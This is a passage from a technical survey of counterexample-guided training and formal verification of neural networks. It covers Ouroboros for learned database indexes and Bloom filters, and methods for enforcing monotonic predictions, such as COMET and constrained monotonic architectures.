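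Their reasoning also applies to Zavatteri and colleagues' corrected pairs. Each stored answer depends on an earlier network's output, so after many rounds the data contains answers based on many discarded networks. Eviction would remove the oldest answers, while a loss that penalises only violations would need no stored answers.

If an input is discarded, the network may break the rule there again, so the usual proof that the loop ends no longer applies. Age is also a poor guide to which inputs to discard. With a linear predictor such as f(x) = a + bx, the smallest change that satisfies all the stored rules depends on at most as many stored points as there are parameters. The other points could be discarded without affecting the result, but the important ones may be the oldest. Neural networks have no such simple limit. A developer could still discard inputs at which the network obeys the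 rule by a wide margin, but would have to evaluate the network on the whole queue to find them.

### Stored counterexamples as a test

Running a network on 100,000 stored inputs usually takes far less time than verifying it, and a single violation is enough to reject the network. In the two-parameter example, checking the stored point x = 1 after the second correction would show that f(1) had fallen to 0.1. The verifier still has to run at the end.

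Polgreen and colleagues use the stored examples to choose among candidate formulas. Their network can propose its 100 most probable formulas at once, and the program checks these against the examples before calling the verifier. If no formula fits every example, the program sends the verifier the one that fits the most.

*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to large language models, which try to work out a hidden regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of text strings. A program compares each proposal with the hidden pattern and returns strings on which they differ. The models often propose patterns that contradict counterexamples already in their prompt. Liu and colleagues therefore check every proposal against the whole "accumulated counterexample set" and ask the model to repair any that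 fail before requesting new counterexamples. Each repair request includes only some of the stored counterexamples.

Without these repairs, success fell from 100% to 86% on the easiest of three groups of patterns, from 86% to 67% on the middle group and from 76% to 67% on the hardest. Each group had 21 patterns and the model tried each one once, so the drops were three, four and two patterns. The repair step also corrects invalid syntax, so checking against stored counterexamples may account for only part of the gain.

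In these examples, the system tests a proposal on counterexamples it used to produce that proposal. Han and colleagues keep a separate store for testing. Their second application is a network that predicts whether a microgrid, a small local power network, will remain stable with given settings. A counterexample is a setting that the network classifies as stable although an exact calculation shows it to be unstable. In every validation round, they draw 40,000 new settings that the network classifies as stable and add any counterexamples among them to "validation set B", which also contains those from all earlier rounds. The network must classify everything in this set as unstable and make no errors on the new sample.

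The developer never trains the network on the counterexamples in set B. If the network fails, the developer searches for other counterexamples and trains on those. A network therefore cannot pass by memorising the stored cases, but the developer must run two searches. On a microgrid with 123 connection points, the network first passed a simpler test on 20,000 new samples within 300 rounds but did not pass validation until round 412. The developer can also use the stored errors to test a different network. One trained on a microgrid with four connection points wrongly approved 67% of the cases in the final set B for the larger microgrid. Because all these checks rely on random samples, passing them is strong evidence of reliability but not a proof for every setting.

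### Finding patterns in the store

Stored counterexamples can also guide the search for new ones. Dreossi and colleagues record them in an "error table", with one row per misclassified picture and columns for features such as car model, background, brightness and car position. For features with a natural order, such as brightness, they calculate the direction in which the counterexamples vary most. For the others, they count which combinations occur most often. The generator then concentrates on pictures with these features.

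In 10,000 attempts, this guided search found 329 counterexamples, compared with 103 for random sampling. However, a method that spreads its samples evenly over the possible pictures found 287 without a table. Adding 250 of the guided counterexamples to the training set gave a precision of 0.766 and a recall of 0.881 on a mixed set of counterexamples, almost the same as adding 750 from random sampling (0.770 and 0.882).

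The tables are less convincing as explanations. In one table of 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a forest road with one white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera. Dreossi and colleagues conclude that the network fails to detect white cars driving away on forest roads. To support this conclusion, they would need to know how often the same combination appears among all generated pictures, including those the network handles correctly. They also interpret the ordered features inconsistently, first describing a feature with a large value in the calculated direction as one that hardly matters, then treating large values as a sign that the network is sensitive to the feature.

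Liu and colleagues combine similar counterexamples into a single entry. If a proposed pattern wrongly rejects every string made of S, a digit and #run, such as S2#run and S8#run, they give the language model the cluster S[0-9]#run. To find such clusters, they convert both patterns into automata, which are diagrams of states connected by characters. Characters that lead from one state to the same next state are interchangeable there, so they can share an entry. A proposal is correct on a cluster only if it gives the right answer for every string in it.

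Clusters raised the success rate from 48% to 86% on the middle group of patterns and from 52% to 76% on the hardest. On a second set of patterns, closer to the ones programmers use, the rate for the hardest group rose from 61% to 78%. With clusters, the same number of entries covers more of the disagreement, and it is harder to satisfy a whole cluster by adding an exception for one string. Liu and colleagues can form exact clusters because they can compare the two patterns in full. For a neural predictor, the nearest equivalent is to store a region of inputs instead of a single point, which requires a way to calculate with the network's outputs over that region.

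## Predictors inside databases and operating systems

Ouroboros (Wei et al., 2023) trains small networks for routine jobs inside other software, such as locating a record in a database or predicting whether a storage device will respond slowly. It uses stored counterexamples both as training data and as a quick test before verification.

### A learned database index

A database index finds the record for a given key, such as a customer number. The usual index is a B-tree, a branching structure that narrows the search step by step. A learned index instead uses a model to predict the key's position in the sorted table, and the database then searches nearby for the exact position. The prediction can be somewhat wrong, but the database needs a limit on the error because that limit determines how far it has to search.

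Keys that are not in the table also have a correct place, between the next smaller and the next larger key. Wei and colleagues therefore write one property for each interval between neighbouring keys. If K[i] is the i-th key, DB(K[i]) its position and ε the permitted error, the property is:

for every key in [K[i], K[i+1]], f(key) lies in [DB(K[i]) − ε, DB(K[i+1]) + ε].

Suppose keys 1040 and 1075 are neighbours at positions 300 and 301, and ε is 10. The network must predict a position between 290 and 311 for every key from 1040 to 1075. If it predicts 315 for key 1060, which is not in the table, that key is a counterexample. Key 1075 also belongs to the next interval, where the lower limit is 291, so its prediction must be within 10 of its true position. A table with 120,000 keys has almost 120,000 such properties, but a program can write all of them because the table contains the positions.

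In their main experiment, Wei and colleagues set ε to 1,000. The database then has to search about 2,000 positions, which takes 11 steps if each step halves the range. Searching all 120,000 positions the same way takes 17 steps, so this guarantee saves only about six steps.

### How Ouroboros corrects a network

Ouroboros uses Neurify, a verifier from 2018 that calculates bounds on the network's output. Wei and colleagues changed Neurify to return several counterexamples from different parts of the input range instead of stopping at the first.

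Ouroboros then samples more inputs around each counterexample to get examples on both sides of the boundary between inputs that satisfy the rule and inputs that break it. If the index fails at key 1060, for instance, Ouroboros adds nearby keys to the training data, each with its correct answer from the table.

Other applications have no such source of answers, so Wei and colleagues add a loss that needs no label. In their example, f(x) must be below 10 whenever x is below 10, but the network gives f(5) = 20. The loss is then

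L = max(f(x) − 10, 0).

The loss is 10 for an output of 20, 3 for an output of 13, and zero for any output up to 10. Training lowers the output until it reaches the limit, after which the loss has no further effect. In the robot experiment, Zavatteri and colleagues instead used the nearest permitted output as a label. Here that label would be about 10, and training would pull an output of 4 up towards it although 4 already satisfies the rule. For a property with satisfaction function s, the label-free loss is max(−s(f(x)), 0). This loss has a small weakness, since an output of exactly 10 has zero loss but breaks a rule that requires less than 10. Replacing 10 with 9.9 in the loss would add a margin.

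After each round of training, Ouroboros runs the network on counterexamples from earlier rounds. If the network still fails on them, Ouroboros retrains it without starting the verifier, a step Wei and colleagues call early rejection. Once a network satisfies almost all the properties, they freeze its first layers and train only the later ones, which makes each correction faster.

The verifier also starts with the properties that failed last time. If only one of 120,000 index properties fails, a verifier that checks them in random order needs about 60,000 checks on average to find it. Properties that held before will probably still hold, so Ouroboros rechecks them only after the others pass.

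### Five applications

Wei and colleagues rebuilt five published applications, simplifying some of the networks because Ouroboros supports only plain feedforward ones. In the table, 4–500–1 means four inputs, one hidden layer of 500 nodes and one output.

| Application | What the network predicts | Property | Network | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned index | Position of a key | Error of at most 1,000 positions | 1–1000–1, then 1–100–1 | 120,000 keys |
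| Memory manager | How long a program will need a piece of memory | At most one lifetime class away from the expected one | 13–300–300–4 | 60,000 memory requests |
| Cardinality estimator | Number of rows a database query will return | A narrower query never gets a higher estimate | 4–500–1 | 100,000 queries |
| Latency predictor | Whether a flash drive will respond fast or slowly | A longer queue never gets a faster prediction | 9–300–300–1 | 60,000 requests |
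| Bloom filter | Whether a location belongs to a set of crime locations | At most 2.5% false positives | 2–50–50–1 | 300,000 locations |

The index has two stages. In the first, the network with 1,000 hidden nodes makes a rough prediction, which selects one of several smaller networks in the second. Each smaller network is responsible for part of the table. The specifications for the cardinality estimator and the latency predictor include monotonicity properties, which relate the outputs at two inputs.

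The next table shows the time in seconds from the start of training to the final network. The plain loop adds the verifier's counterexamples to the next round of training and does nothing else. Ordinary training includes no verification.

| Application | Ordinary training | Plain loop | Ouroboros without early rejection | Ouroboros | Speed-up over plain loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned index | 34 | 47 | 47 | 47 | 1.0× |
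| Memory manager | 5 | 175 | 14 | 25 | 7.0× |
| Cardinality estimator | 19 | 114 | 41 | 43 | 2.7× |
| Latency predictor | 3 | 90 | 47 | 47 | 1.9× |
| Bloom filter | 1 | over 600 | 521 | 474 | over 1.3× |

Wei and colleagues report an average speed-up of 2.8×. This average counts the Bloom filter's speed-up as 1.3×, which is a lower bound because they stopped the plain loop after 600 seconds. Without the memory manager, the average would be 1.7×. The index does not test the correction method, since its largest network satisfied its properties after the first round of training.

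Most of the speed-up comes from the additional counterexamples and the samples around them, which reduced the memory manager's time from 175 to 14 seconds and the cardinality estimator's from 114 to 41. Early rejection reduced the Bloom filter's time by 9%, but with it the memory manager took 11 seconds longer and the cardinality estimator took 2 seconds longer. The 2-second difference may be chance. The latency predictor took 47 seconds with the complete system in the main comparison but 53 in the ablation, which switches techniques on one at a time, so differences of a few seconds mean little. Without early rejection, the average speed-up would have been about 3.9×.

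Early rejection saves time only if verification takes long compared with the extra training that rejection causes. Wei and colleagues explain that verification was fairly fast in the other four applications, whereas the Bloom filter's property takes a lot of computation to verify. But they also describe this property as hard to learn but easy to verify, and report that training took most of the Bloom filter's time. Their results therefore do not show when early rejection is worthwhile. It would probably help more with a large network whose verification takes hours.

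### Accuracy on ordinary data and on counterexamples

Wei and colleagues held out 20% of the data from each application for testing. They also tested the networks on a "specification" data set, made up of counterexamples the verifier found during training. This comparison excludes the index because its original design already substitutes a B-tree for any network that fails its property.

| Application | Test data, ordinary network | Test data, verified network | Specification data, ordinary network | Specification data, verified network |
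|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory manager | 86.0% | 87.6% | 23.2% | 100% |
| Cardinality estimator | 88.9% | 88.0% | 1.6% | 100% |
| Latency predictor | 96.1% | 97.7% | 1.9% | 100% |
| Bloom filter | 99.9% | 99.5% | 4.7% | 78.6% |

Verification reduced accuracy on the test data little, if at all. Wei and colleagues suggest it may even have helped the latency predictor, because a longer queue tends to mean a longer wait, and a network that has to respect this is less likely to learn accidental patterns. The changes are small, though, and could partly reflect different training runs.

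The contrast on the specification data is less informative than it looks. The data set consists of inputs at which some network broke the rule, so an ordinary network should be expected to score low. The cardinality estimator's 1.6% therefore does not show how often it would break the rule on real queries. The verified network trained on these counterexamples, and the verifier then proved that it obeys the rule everywhere, so its 100% follows from the proof. Measuring how much the proof matters in practice would require counting how often the ordinary network breaks the rule on real queries.

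### The Bloom filter and probabilistic properties

A conventional Bloom filter is a compact record of a set, used to test whether an item is in the set. The test sometimes gives a false positive, which is a match for an item that is not in the set, but it never misses an item that is. The learned version takes a latitude and longitude and predicts whether the location is among the recorded crime locations in Boston.

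Since a Bloom filter may make some mistakes, its property does not have to hold for every input. Wei and colleagues call this a probabilistic specification. It requires that f(x) lie in Y on more than a share P of the input set X. By default, all inputs count as equally likely, so the share is a volume:

volume of {x in X : f(x) in Y} / volume of X > P.

Ouroboros checks this by splitting the input set into boxes, verifying each one and adding up the volume of those that pass. Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 100, the rule must hold on at least 95% of that range, and the network breaks it only between 63 and 65. The verifier cannot prove the rule for the whole range, so Ouroboros halves it and keeps halving the parts that fail. The verifier proves the rule from 0 to 50, from 75 to 100, from 50 to 62.5, from 68.75 to 75 and from 65.625 to 68.75. These parts add up to 96.875%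 of the range, so Ouroboros accepts the network without finding exactly where the violations begin and end. If a part still fails when it is too small to split, Ouroboros counts it as unsafe, and it rejects the network once the unsafe parts exceed 5% of the range.

The resulting share is proven rather than estimated from random samples. The method suits networks with few inputs, because the number of boxes can grow very quickly with the number of inputs. Halving every side of the input range once gives 4 boxes for the Bloom filter's two inputs but 8,192 for the memory manager's 13.

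This also explains the Bloom filter's 78.6%. The verified network may give false positives on up to 2.5% of the area, and the specification data consist of counterexamples close to the boundary between yes and no answers, where mistakes are most likely. The network can therefore fail on a fifth of these difficult points and still satisfy the property.

The guarantee is about area, but users may ask about some parts of a city more often than others. If most queries concern places near crime locations and the errors are there too, the share of wrong answers could be far above 2.5%. Developers can supply a different distribution of inputs, but then the guarantee depends on how well that distribution matches real use. The requirement that Wei and colleagues set also limits only false positives, so the learned Bloom filter, unlike a conventional one, could meet the requirement and still miss some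 members of the set.

The ordinary network shows why the property is useful. It scored 99.9% on the test data, yet its false-positive rate was 56.2%, compared with 2.2% for the verified network. Both figures can be right only if the test data contained very few locations outside the set, or only easy ones. If there were very few, a network that always answers yes would also get a nearly perfect score.

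### Comparison with conventional data structures

Wei and colleagues also tested how well the verified networks work as parts of a system. For the index, they used 150,000 keys from a standard benchmark and compared the networks with a B-tree and a recursive model index (RMI). An RMI is a learned index made of simple models, which were mostly linear in this test.

| Index | Time for one lookup | Lookups per second | Size | Average error | Largest error |
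|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified network | 351 µs | 9.8 million | 47 KB | 245 | 906 |
| Ordinary network | 377 µs | 9.8 million | 47 KB | 239 | 905 |
| RMI | 0.041 µs | 24.5 million | 49 KB | 0.7 | 8 |
| B-tree | 0.195 µs | 5.1 million | 337 KB | – | – |

A single lookup took about 1,800 times as long with the verified network as with the B-tree. Wei and colleagues attribute this to unoptimised code and the time spent moving data to and from the graphics processor. The network completed more lookups per second than the B-tree, but only by processing many keys at once on a graphics processor, while the B-tree handled them one by one on an ordinary processor. The RMI was faster by both measures, and its largest error was 8 positions, compared with 906 for the verified network. Linear models work very well for a single numerical key, and Wei and colleagues expect neural networks to be more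 useful for keys with many dimensions, such as text. Verification added a guarantee for unmeasured keys but did not make the predictions noticeably better, since the ordinary network's largest measured error was also below 1,000.

The learned Bloom filter is harder to justify. Verification made it far more reliable, but a conventional filter still did better on every measure in the comparison. The conventional filter had 2.0% false positives, took 3 µs per query and used 325 KB, while the verified network had 2.2% false positives, took 85 µs and used 1,965 KB. The network in the training experiment had two hidden layers of 50 nodes, which need only about 11 KB, so the comparison may have used a larger network.

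### Counterexamples or a penalty on bounds

A developer can also train without storing counterexamples, by penalising the worst output that the verifier's bounds allow on each interval. Wei and colleagues tried both approaches on an index made of one network with four layers of 128 nodes, using 145,000 artificial keys. The counterexample loop produced a verified network in 4 hours, but training with the penalty did not succeed within the 24-hour time limit.

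They offer two reasons for preferring counterexamples in such applications. Developers can choose what percentage of the training data comes from the specification, and networks in computer systems often have fewer than a dozen inputs, so a search can cover the input range well. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment covers one small network and one implementation of the penalty. The formula they give is also unusual:

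(computed bound − permitted limit)².

Suppose the permitted upper limit is 1,301 and the verifier shows that no output in the interval exceeds 700. The property holds, yet the penalty is (1,301 − 700)², or 361,201, so training pushes the bound up towards the limit. A penalty that applies only when the bound exceeds the limit would be zero here. If the program follows the formula literally, its penalty could have contributed to the failure, and training with a better one might have finished in time.

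The design of the index probably matters as much as the training method. Ouroboros needed 47 seconds for the two-stage index, in which each small network covers part of the table, compared with 4 hours for the single network.

*C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), later renamed Canopy, obtained better results with bounds in a different application. Its network controls the congestion window, which is the amount of data a computer may send over the internet before it has to wait for acknowledgements. C3 builds on Orca, in which a network outputs a number a between −1 and 1 and multiplies the window suggested by a conventional method by 2^(2a). The network can therefore set the window to between a quarter and four times the suggested size. One desirable rule is that the window must not grow while data packets are waiting in long queues.

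For a range of network conditions, their verifier calculates an interval that contains every output the controller could give. The training reward depends partly on the distance between this interval and the permitted one. A verdict of "proved" or "not proved" would be a poor training signal, because most neural networks fail early in training and the verdict doesn't distinguish a near miss from a serious violation. Training also doesn't require knowing the correct window size.

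The new controller reduced the 95th percentile of queueing delay by up to 78% compared with Orca, with similar use of bandwidth. However, Yang and colleagues claim certificates only for "large subsets of the input space", whereas Ouroboros continues until the network fully satisfies its specification. The controller results show that bounds can improve behaviour in bad conditions, but they don't contradict the finding that counterexamples were faster for the index, where every interval had to pass.

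### Newer verifiers and automatic specifications

Verifiers can now handle much larger networks of this kind. The annual competition for verification programs includes a benchmark called NN4Sys, which Cheng Tan, a co-author of Ouroboros, helped to develop. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes NN4Sys as containing two networks for learned indexes, four for cardinality estimation and five that choose the quality of a video stream. These networks have between 33,000 and 37 million parameters, compared with about 96,000 for the memory manager, the largest single network among the five applications in Ouroboros.

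In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in the benchmark within the time limits. Vibecheck proved 184, PyRAT 163, NeuralSAT 121 and nnenum only 22. The team behind α,β-CROWN also proposed the benchmark, which may have given their verifier an advantage. Since all the properties are true, the results don't show how quickly a verifier would find counterexamples in a faulty network of this size, or how many rounds of retraining that network would need. The benchmark also simplifies the applications. Its learned indexes use one larger network instead of two stages, because verifiers have difficulty with the step in which the first stage selects a network in the second.

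Writing the specification is another obstacle. This is easy for the learned index because the table determines every property, but for the memory manager a programmer has to decide how long each kind of object should last. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, including Tan, 2024) generates specifications from data. It fits a decision tree that divides the input range into boxes whose examples have similar outputs, then derives a permitted output range for each box from the examples inside it.

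They judge a specification by its precision, the share of covered examples that satisfy it, and its recall, how much of the data it covers. The F1 score combines the two. In experiments with four applications, the generated specifications had F1 scores up to 53% higher than those written by people. The F1 score favours broad coverage, so a rule about a rare but dangerous situation would score poorly even if it were the most important.

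Jin and colleagues also calculate a statistical guarantee for each rule's accuracy. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the true accuracy is at most 0.55 percentage points below the measured accuracy. But they count every example outside a rule's box as correct. If a box contains 100 of the 50,000 examples and all 100 break the rule, its measured accuracy is still 99.8%. Their proof also assumes that the rule was fixed before anyone looked at the data, although the program derives the rules from the same examples. Using separate data to generate and certify the rules would remove this second problem.

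Such rules may be useful for finding suspicious predictions for a person to examine. Using them in a counterexample-guided loop is riskier, because the loop enforces a rule on every input in the box. Where the rule is wrong, the loop would train the network to give wrong answers, and the verifier would accept them.

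## Predictors whose output must rise with an input

People often know whether a prediction should rise or fall when an input changes, even if they don't know the correct value. An estate agent may be unsure what a flat is worth but certain that it should not cost less than a smaller flat that is otherwise the same. A rule like this doesn't require the table of correct answers that the learned index had or the programmer-chosen limits that the memory manager needed.

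A predictor f is monotonic in feature i, one of the numbers in its input, if for any two inputs x and x′ that agree in every other feature,

xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

The output may stay level as the input rises, but it must not fall. If the output should never rise with the input, as with a car's fuel economy when its weight increases, the developer negates the feature and uses the same definition.

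### Counterexamples come in pairs

Suppose a network estimates the price of flats, and its estimate must rise with floor area. For one street, building age and number of rooms, it gives 240,000 euros for 60 m², 262,000 for 70 m², 255,000 for 80 m², 248,000 for 90 m² and 290,000 for 100 m², and the estimate changes linearly between these sizes. The flats of 70 and 80 m² together form a counterexample, and those of 70 and 90 m² form a worse one, with a drop of 14,000 euros. Neither price breaks the rule by itself, so the pair does not show whether the estimate for 70 m² is too high or the one for 90 m² is too low. Polgreen and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with pairs of program states.

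The earlier definition of a property still works if X is the set of ordered pairs (x, x′) and the satisfaction function is f(x′) − f(x). A solver then needs two copies of the network, as it did for the robot rule that compared two scenes, although Ouroboros avoids this by bounding the network's gradient. If the output must rise with each of several features, the solver can check each feature separately, because any permitted change from x to x′ can be made one feature at a time, and if no single step lowers the output, the whole change doesn't either.

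In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues (2020) search for such pairs with a solver that can also return the worst violation. They use the solver both at prediction time and during training.

### Correcting each prediction with an envelope

The first method leaves the network unchanged and corrects its output whenever somebody asks for a prediction. Let S be the set of features in which the output must rise. The upper envelope is

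U(x) = max f(z) over all z in X with zᵢ ≤ xᵢ for i in S and zₖ = xₖ for every other feature k.

A flat therefore costs at least as much as the network would charge for any smaller flat that is otherwise the same. The lower envelope L(x) is the minimum of f(z) over the inputs with zᵢ ≥ xᵢ instead. In the example, with prices in thousands of euros:

| Floor area | Network | Upper envelope | Lower envelope |
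|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m² | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| 70 m² | 262 | 262 | 248 |
| 80 m² | 255 | 262 | 248 |
| 90 m² | 248 | 262 | 248 |
| 100 m² | 290 | 290 | 290 |

To prove that U is monotonic, let x and x′ be inputs with xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every i in S and all other features equal. Any z that counts towards U(x) also counts towards U(x′), because zᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and zₖ = xₖ = x′ₖ. U(x′) is therefore a maximum over a set that contains every input considered for U(x), so U(x) ≤ U(x′). The same argument with minima works for L. Neither proof depends on how the network was trained.

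If the true answers are monotonic, the envelope cannot increase the network's largest error either. Suppose the network is never wrong by more than e, and U(x) takes its value from the input z. Then U(x) = f(z) is at most the true answer at z plus e, which is at most the true answer at x plus e. U(x) is also at least f(x), which is at least the true answer at x minus e. But e must bound the error over the whole input range, including flats that nobody would build. If the network predicts a price of 900,000 euros for an imaginary 5 m² flat with four bedrooms, the upper envelope predicts at least that for every larger flat that is otherwise the same.

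The guarantee also depends on using the same envelope for every input. A system that used U for the 70 m² flat and L for the 80 m² flat would give 262 and 248, so the prediction would again fall as the area rises. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore use a single envelope, whichever fits the training data better. The solver must also find the worst violation every time. For a 90 m² flat, a verifier that exits early might stop at the 80 m² flat and return 255, which is lower than the 262 that U gives at 80 m².

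With several monotonic features, the solver can check monotonicity one feature at a time, but it has to search all the features jointly to correct the output. In an example from Sivaraman and colleagues, the output should rise with each of two features, and f(3, 3) = 10, f(1, 5) = 8 and f(7, 2) = 6. At (3, 5), searching along each feature separately finds (1, 5) and (3, 3), so the corrected output is 10. At (7, 5), it finds (1, 5) and (7, 2), so the corrected output drops to 8 even though the first feature has risen. A joint search at (7, 5) also considers (3, 3) and returns at least 10.

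With one monotonic feature, the solver searches only along a line, because the query fixes all the other features. For a fuel-economy network with three layers of 12 nodes, the correction added a few seconds to each prediction, whereas finding the worst pair anywhere in the input range took 48 minutes. A few seconds is still very long for a network that needs only about 400 multiplications per prediction. The correction time grew much faster with the size of the network than with the number of monotonic features, and Sivaraman and colleagues plot times on a scale of up to 120 seconds for networks of up to three layers of 128 nodes. Such delays are acceptable for a loan decision but too long for a database index.

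### Adding the violations to training

The second method retrains the network. For each training example, the solver looks for the worst violation among inputs with lower values of the monotonic features and the worst among inputs with higher values. Starting from training examples shortens the search and makes unrealistic inputs less likely. A search over all pairs of inputs could return a pair unlike anything in the data.

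When the network predicts a number, the counterexamples and the training example are all labelled with the average of the network's current predictions for them. For the 80 m² flat, the worst violations are at 70 m² (262) and 90 m² (248), and the network's prediction for the flat itself is 255. The average is 255, so training pulls all three prices towards it and flattens the dip. The average does not include the recorded sale price, so the predictions become consistent with each other but not necessarily right. When the network predicts a class, such as whether a patient has heart disease, the counterexamples take the label of the training example.

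Sivaraman and colleagues recompute the counterexamples for every batch in every epoch instead of keeping them, so outdated labels do not affect later training. This requires many solver calls, and the network may lose corrections that a counterexample queue would have preserved. Unlike the loop in the robot experiment, theirs runs for a fixed number of epochs, 40 in the main comparison, whether or not any violations remain.

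### Violations and accuracy

They tested both methods on four public data sets, each split at random into training and test data three times (once for the income data). The networks had three layers of 12 or 16 nodes. In the table, "violations" means test examples for which the solver found a counterexample, before and after retraining. There were about 78 test examples for fuel economy, 101 for house prices and 61 for heart disease. The other columns give the mean squared error for fuel economy and house prices, and accuracy for heart disease and income. COMET is retraining and the envelope used together.

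| Task and monotonic features | Violations before | Violations after | Ordinary network | Envelope only | Retraining only | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy: weight | 5 | 2 | 9.33 | 9.19 | 9.04 | 8.92 |
| Fuel economy: engine displacement | 37 | 10.3 | 9.33 | 9.63 | 9.08 | 9.11 |
| Fuel economy: weight, displacement | 42.7 | 22.7 | 9.33 | 9.63 | 8.86 | 8.89 |
| Fuel economy: weight, displacement, horsepower | 39.3 | 15 | 9.33 | 9.63 | 8.63 | 8.81 |
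| House prices: rooms | 8 | 6.3 | 14.37 | 14.19 | 12.24 | 11.54 |
| House prices: crime rate | 19 | 8 | 14.37 | 14.02 | 11.66 | 11.07 |
| Heart disease: blood pressure | 49 | 7 | 85% | 85% | 86% | 86% |
| Heart disease: cholesterol | 53 | 10.7 | 85% | 85% | 85% | 87% |
| Heart disease: both | 60.3 | 40.3 | 85% | 85% | 86% | 86% |
| Income: capital gain | 1,903 | 700 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Income: hours worked | 84 | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

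Ordinary training does not produce monotonic networks, even where the feature and the answer are known to be related. With both heart-disease features in the rule, 99% of patients had a violation before retraining and about two thirds still had one afterwards. The individual counts need some caution. Violations seem to fall when horsepower is added to the rule, which is impossible if the network is unchanged. A table in the paper's appendix lists the many income violations under hours worked instead of capital gain, so one of the two tables probably has those rows swapped.

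Retraining removed 62% of the violations on average and removed all of them in one of eleven cases. Even that result does not prove that the whole network is monotonic, because the solver checked each test example across the entire range of the feature but did not check people outside the data. The envelope guarantees monotonic predictions for everyone, but it requires the solver for every prediction, even after retraining, because the system cannot identify in advance which predictions need no correction.

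A developer could avoid that overhead by proving once that the whole network is monotonic. Xingchao Liu and others published a method for this at the same time. It raises a penalty on violations until the network passes verification.

The envelope alone changed accuracy very little. Retraining lowered the error in all six regression cases, by as much as 19% alone and 23% with the envelope. This is consistent with the idea that monotonicity stops a network from learning noise. But there were only three splits, and the fuel-economy errors varied by about 3 between them, more than any of the improvements. In another test, Sivaraman and colleagues added examples that contradicted the rule, equal to 1% of the data. COMET again had lower errors than the ordinary network in every regression case. But these averages can move considerably by chance. In the house-price case where the rule was about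 rooms, the ordinary network's error was lower with the corrupted data (12.79) than with the clean data (14.37).

When Sivaraman and colleagues kept the network with the fewest violations instead of the one with the lowest training error, its envelope had a higher prediction error than the original network's. As in the robot experiment, a network may have few violations simply because it has learned less.

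### Networks that cannot break the rule

A third approach uses a type of network that is monotonic whatever values its trained parameters take. In the simplest version, no weight is negative and every activation function is increasing. If an input rises, no node in the first layer can fall, so no node in the second layer can fall, and so on up to the output. To keep the weights from becoming negative, the developer trains an unrestricted number w and uses |w| or eʷ as the weight. Features that the monotonicity rule doesn't cover can first pass through ordinary layers.

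Sivaraman and colleagues objected in 2020 that such designs "significantly" restrict what a network can learn. This is true of the simplest design, a ReLU network without negative weights. Such a network is always convex, so its slope can only increase, and it cannot represent a price that rises steeply up to 50 m² and more slowly after that. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* that it cannot represent some convex functions either. An example is max(x₁, x₂), the number of hours a job takes if its two tasks run in parallel and take x₁ and x₂ hours. No network of this type can approximate that function arbitrarily well, however large it is. Making the first task slightly longer delays the job at (0.6, 0.2) but not at (0.6, 0.9), so raising x₂ can reduce the effect of x₁. This cannot happen in a ReLU network without negative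 weights, because raising an input can switch nodes on but never off.

Newer designs remove this restriction. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, alternate ReLU with its mirror image, min(0, x), which is level for high values instead of low ones. For example, max(0, min(0, x) + 1) is zero up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and then stays there, so it is not convex. They prove that a network with three hidden layers of this kind can match any monotonic function at any finite number of points. In their final design, each layer computes

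W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b,

where σ is the activation function, W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. As x rises, σ(−x) falls or stays level, and a negative weight turns a fall into a rise. The weights can therefore have any sign, and ordinary training works without a solver or a penalty.

In *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) use a network that learns a separate curve for each connection. Each coefficient of a curve is the previous one plus eʷ, where w is a trained number, so the coefficients increase and the curve rises. The table compares these designs with the older results on two of the data sets, with the rule covering all the monotonic features.

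| Method | Fuel economy, squared error | Heart disease, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, 2020 | 9.33 ± 3.22 | 85 ± 4% |
| Deep lattice network, monotonic by construction, tested in 2020 | 13.34 ± 2.42 | 86 ± 2% |
| COMET, 2020 | 8.81 ± 1.81 | 86 ± 3% |
| Sartor and colleagues, 2025 | 7.34 ± 0.46 | 94 ± 1% |
| Krasnov and colleagues, 2026 | 6.7 ± 4.2 | 89.6% |

These figures come from different experiments with different data splits, and on 61 patients the gap between 86% and 94% is only five people. Still, they show that building in monotonicity no longer clearly reduces accuracy on such data. A monotonic network may need to be larger, though. Krasnov and colleagues prove that if a network describes its inputs with N features and these form ball-shaped groups, then at most 2N monotonic features are needed to preserve the same groups. Their method splits each feature that both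 rises and falls into a rising part and a falling part and stores them separately. They prove only that suitable features exist, not that training will find them. In experiments on pictures of digits and measurements of beans, ordinary networks with N features scored between monotonic networks with N features and those with 2N.

### Choosing between them

Some users cannot accept any violations. Yew Lee Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, argues that in regulated lending, a score that falls when a borrower's exposure rises is inadmissible however accurate it is. Retraining on counterexamples alone would therefore not be enough. Tan's network reads a series of exposures, such as monthly balances, and keeps two running numbers:

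eₜ = α·eₜ₋₁ + g₁(xₜ)

mₜ = max(mₜ₋₁, g₂(xₜ))

Here α lies between 0 and 1, and g₁ and g₂ never decrease. The first number is a total in which older exposures count for less, and the second is the highest exposure so far. Neither can fall if any past exposure rises, so a score that rises with both is monotonic in every past exposure. An auditor can check this in a few lines without running a solver. In a companion study that Tan cites, the constraint produced no violations and reduced AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, by less than 0.0017. That study used data from artificial monotonic mechanisms, which suits the constraint.

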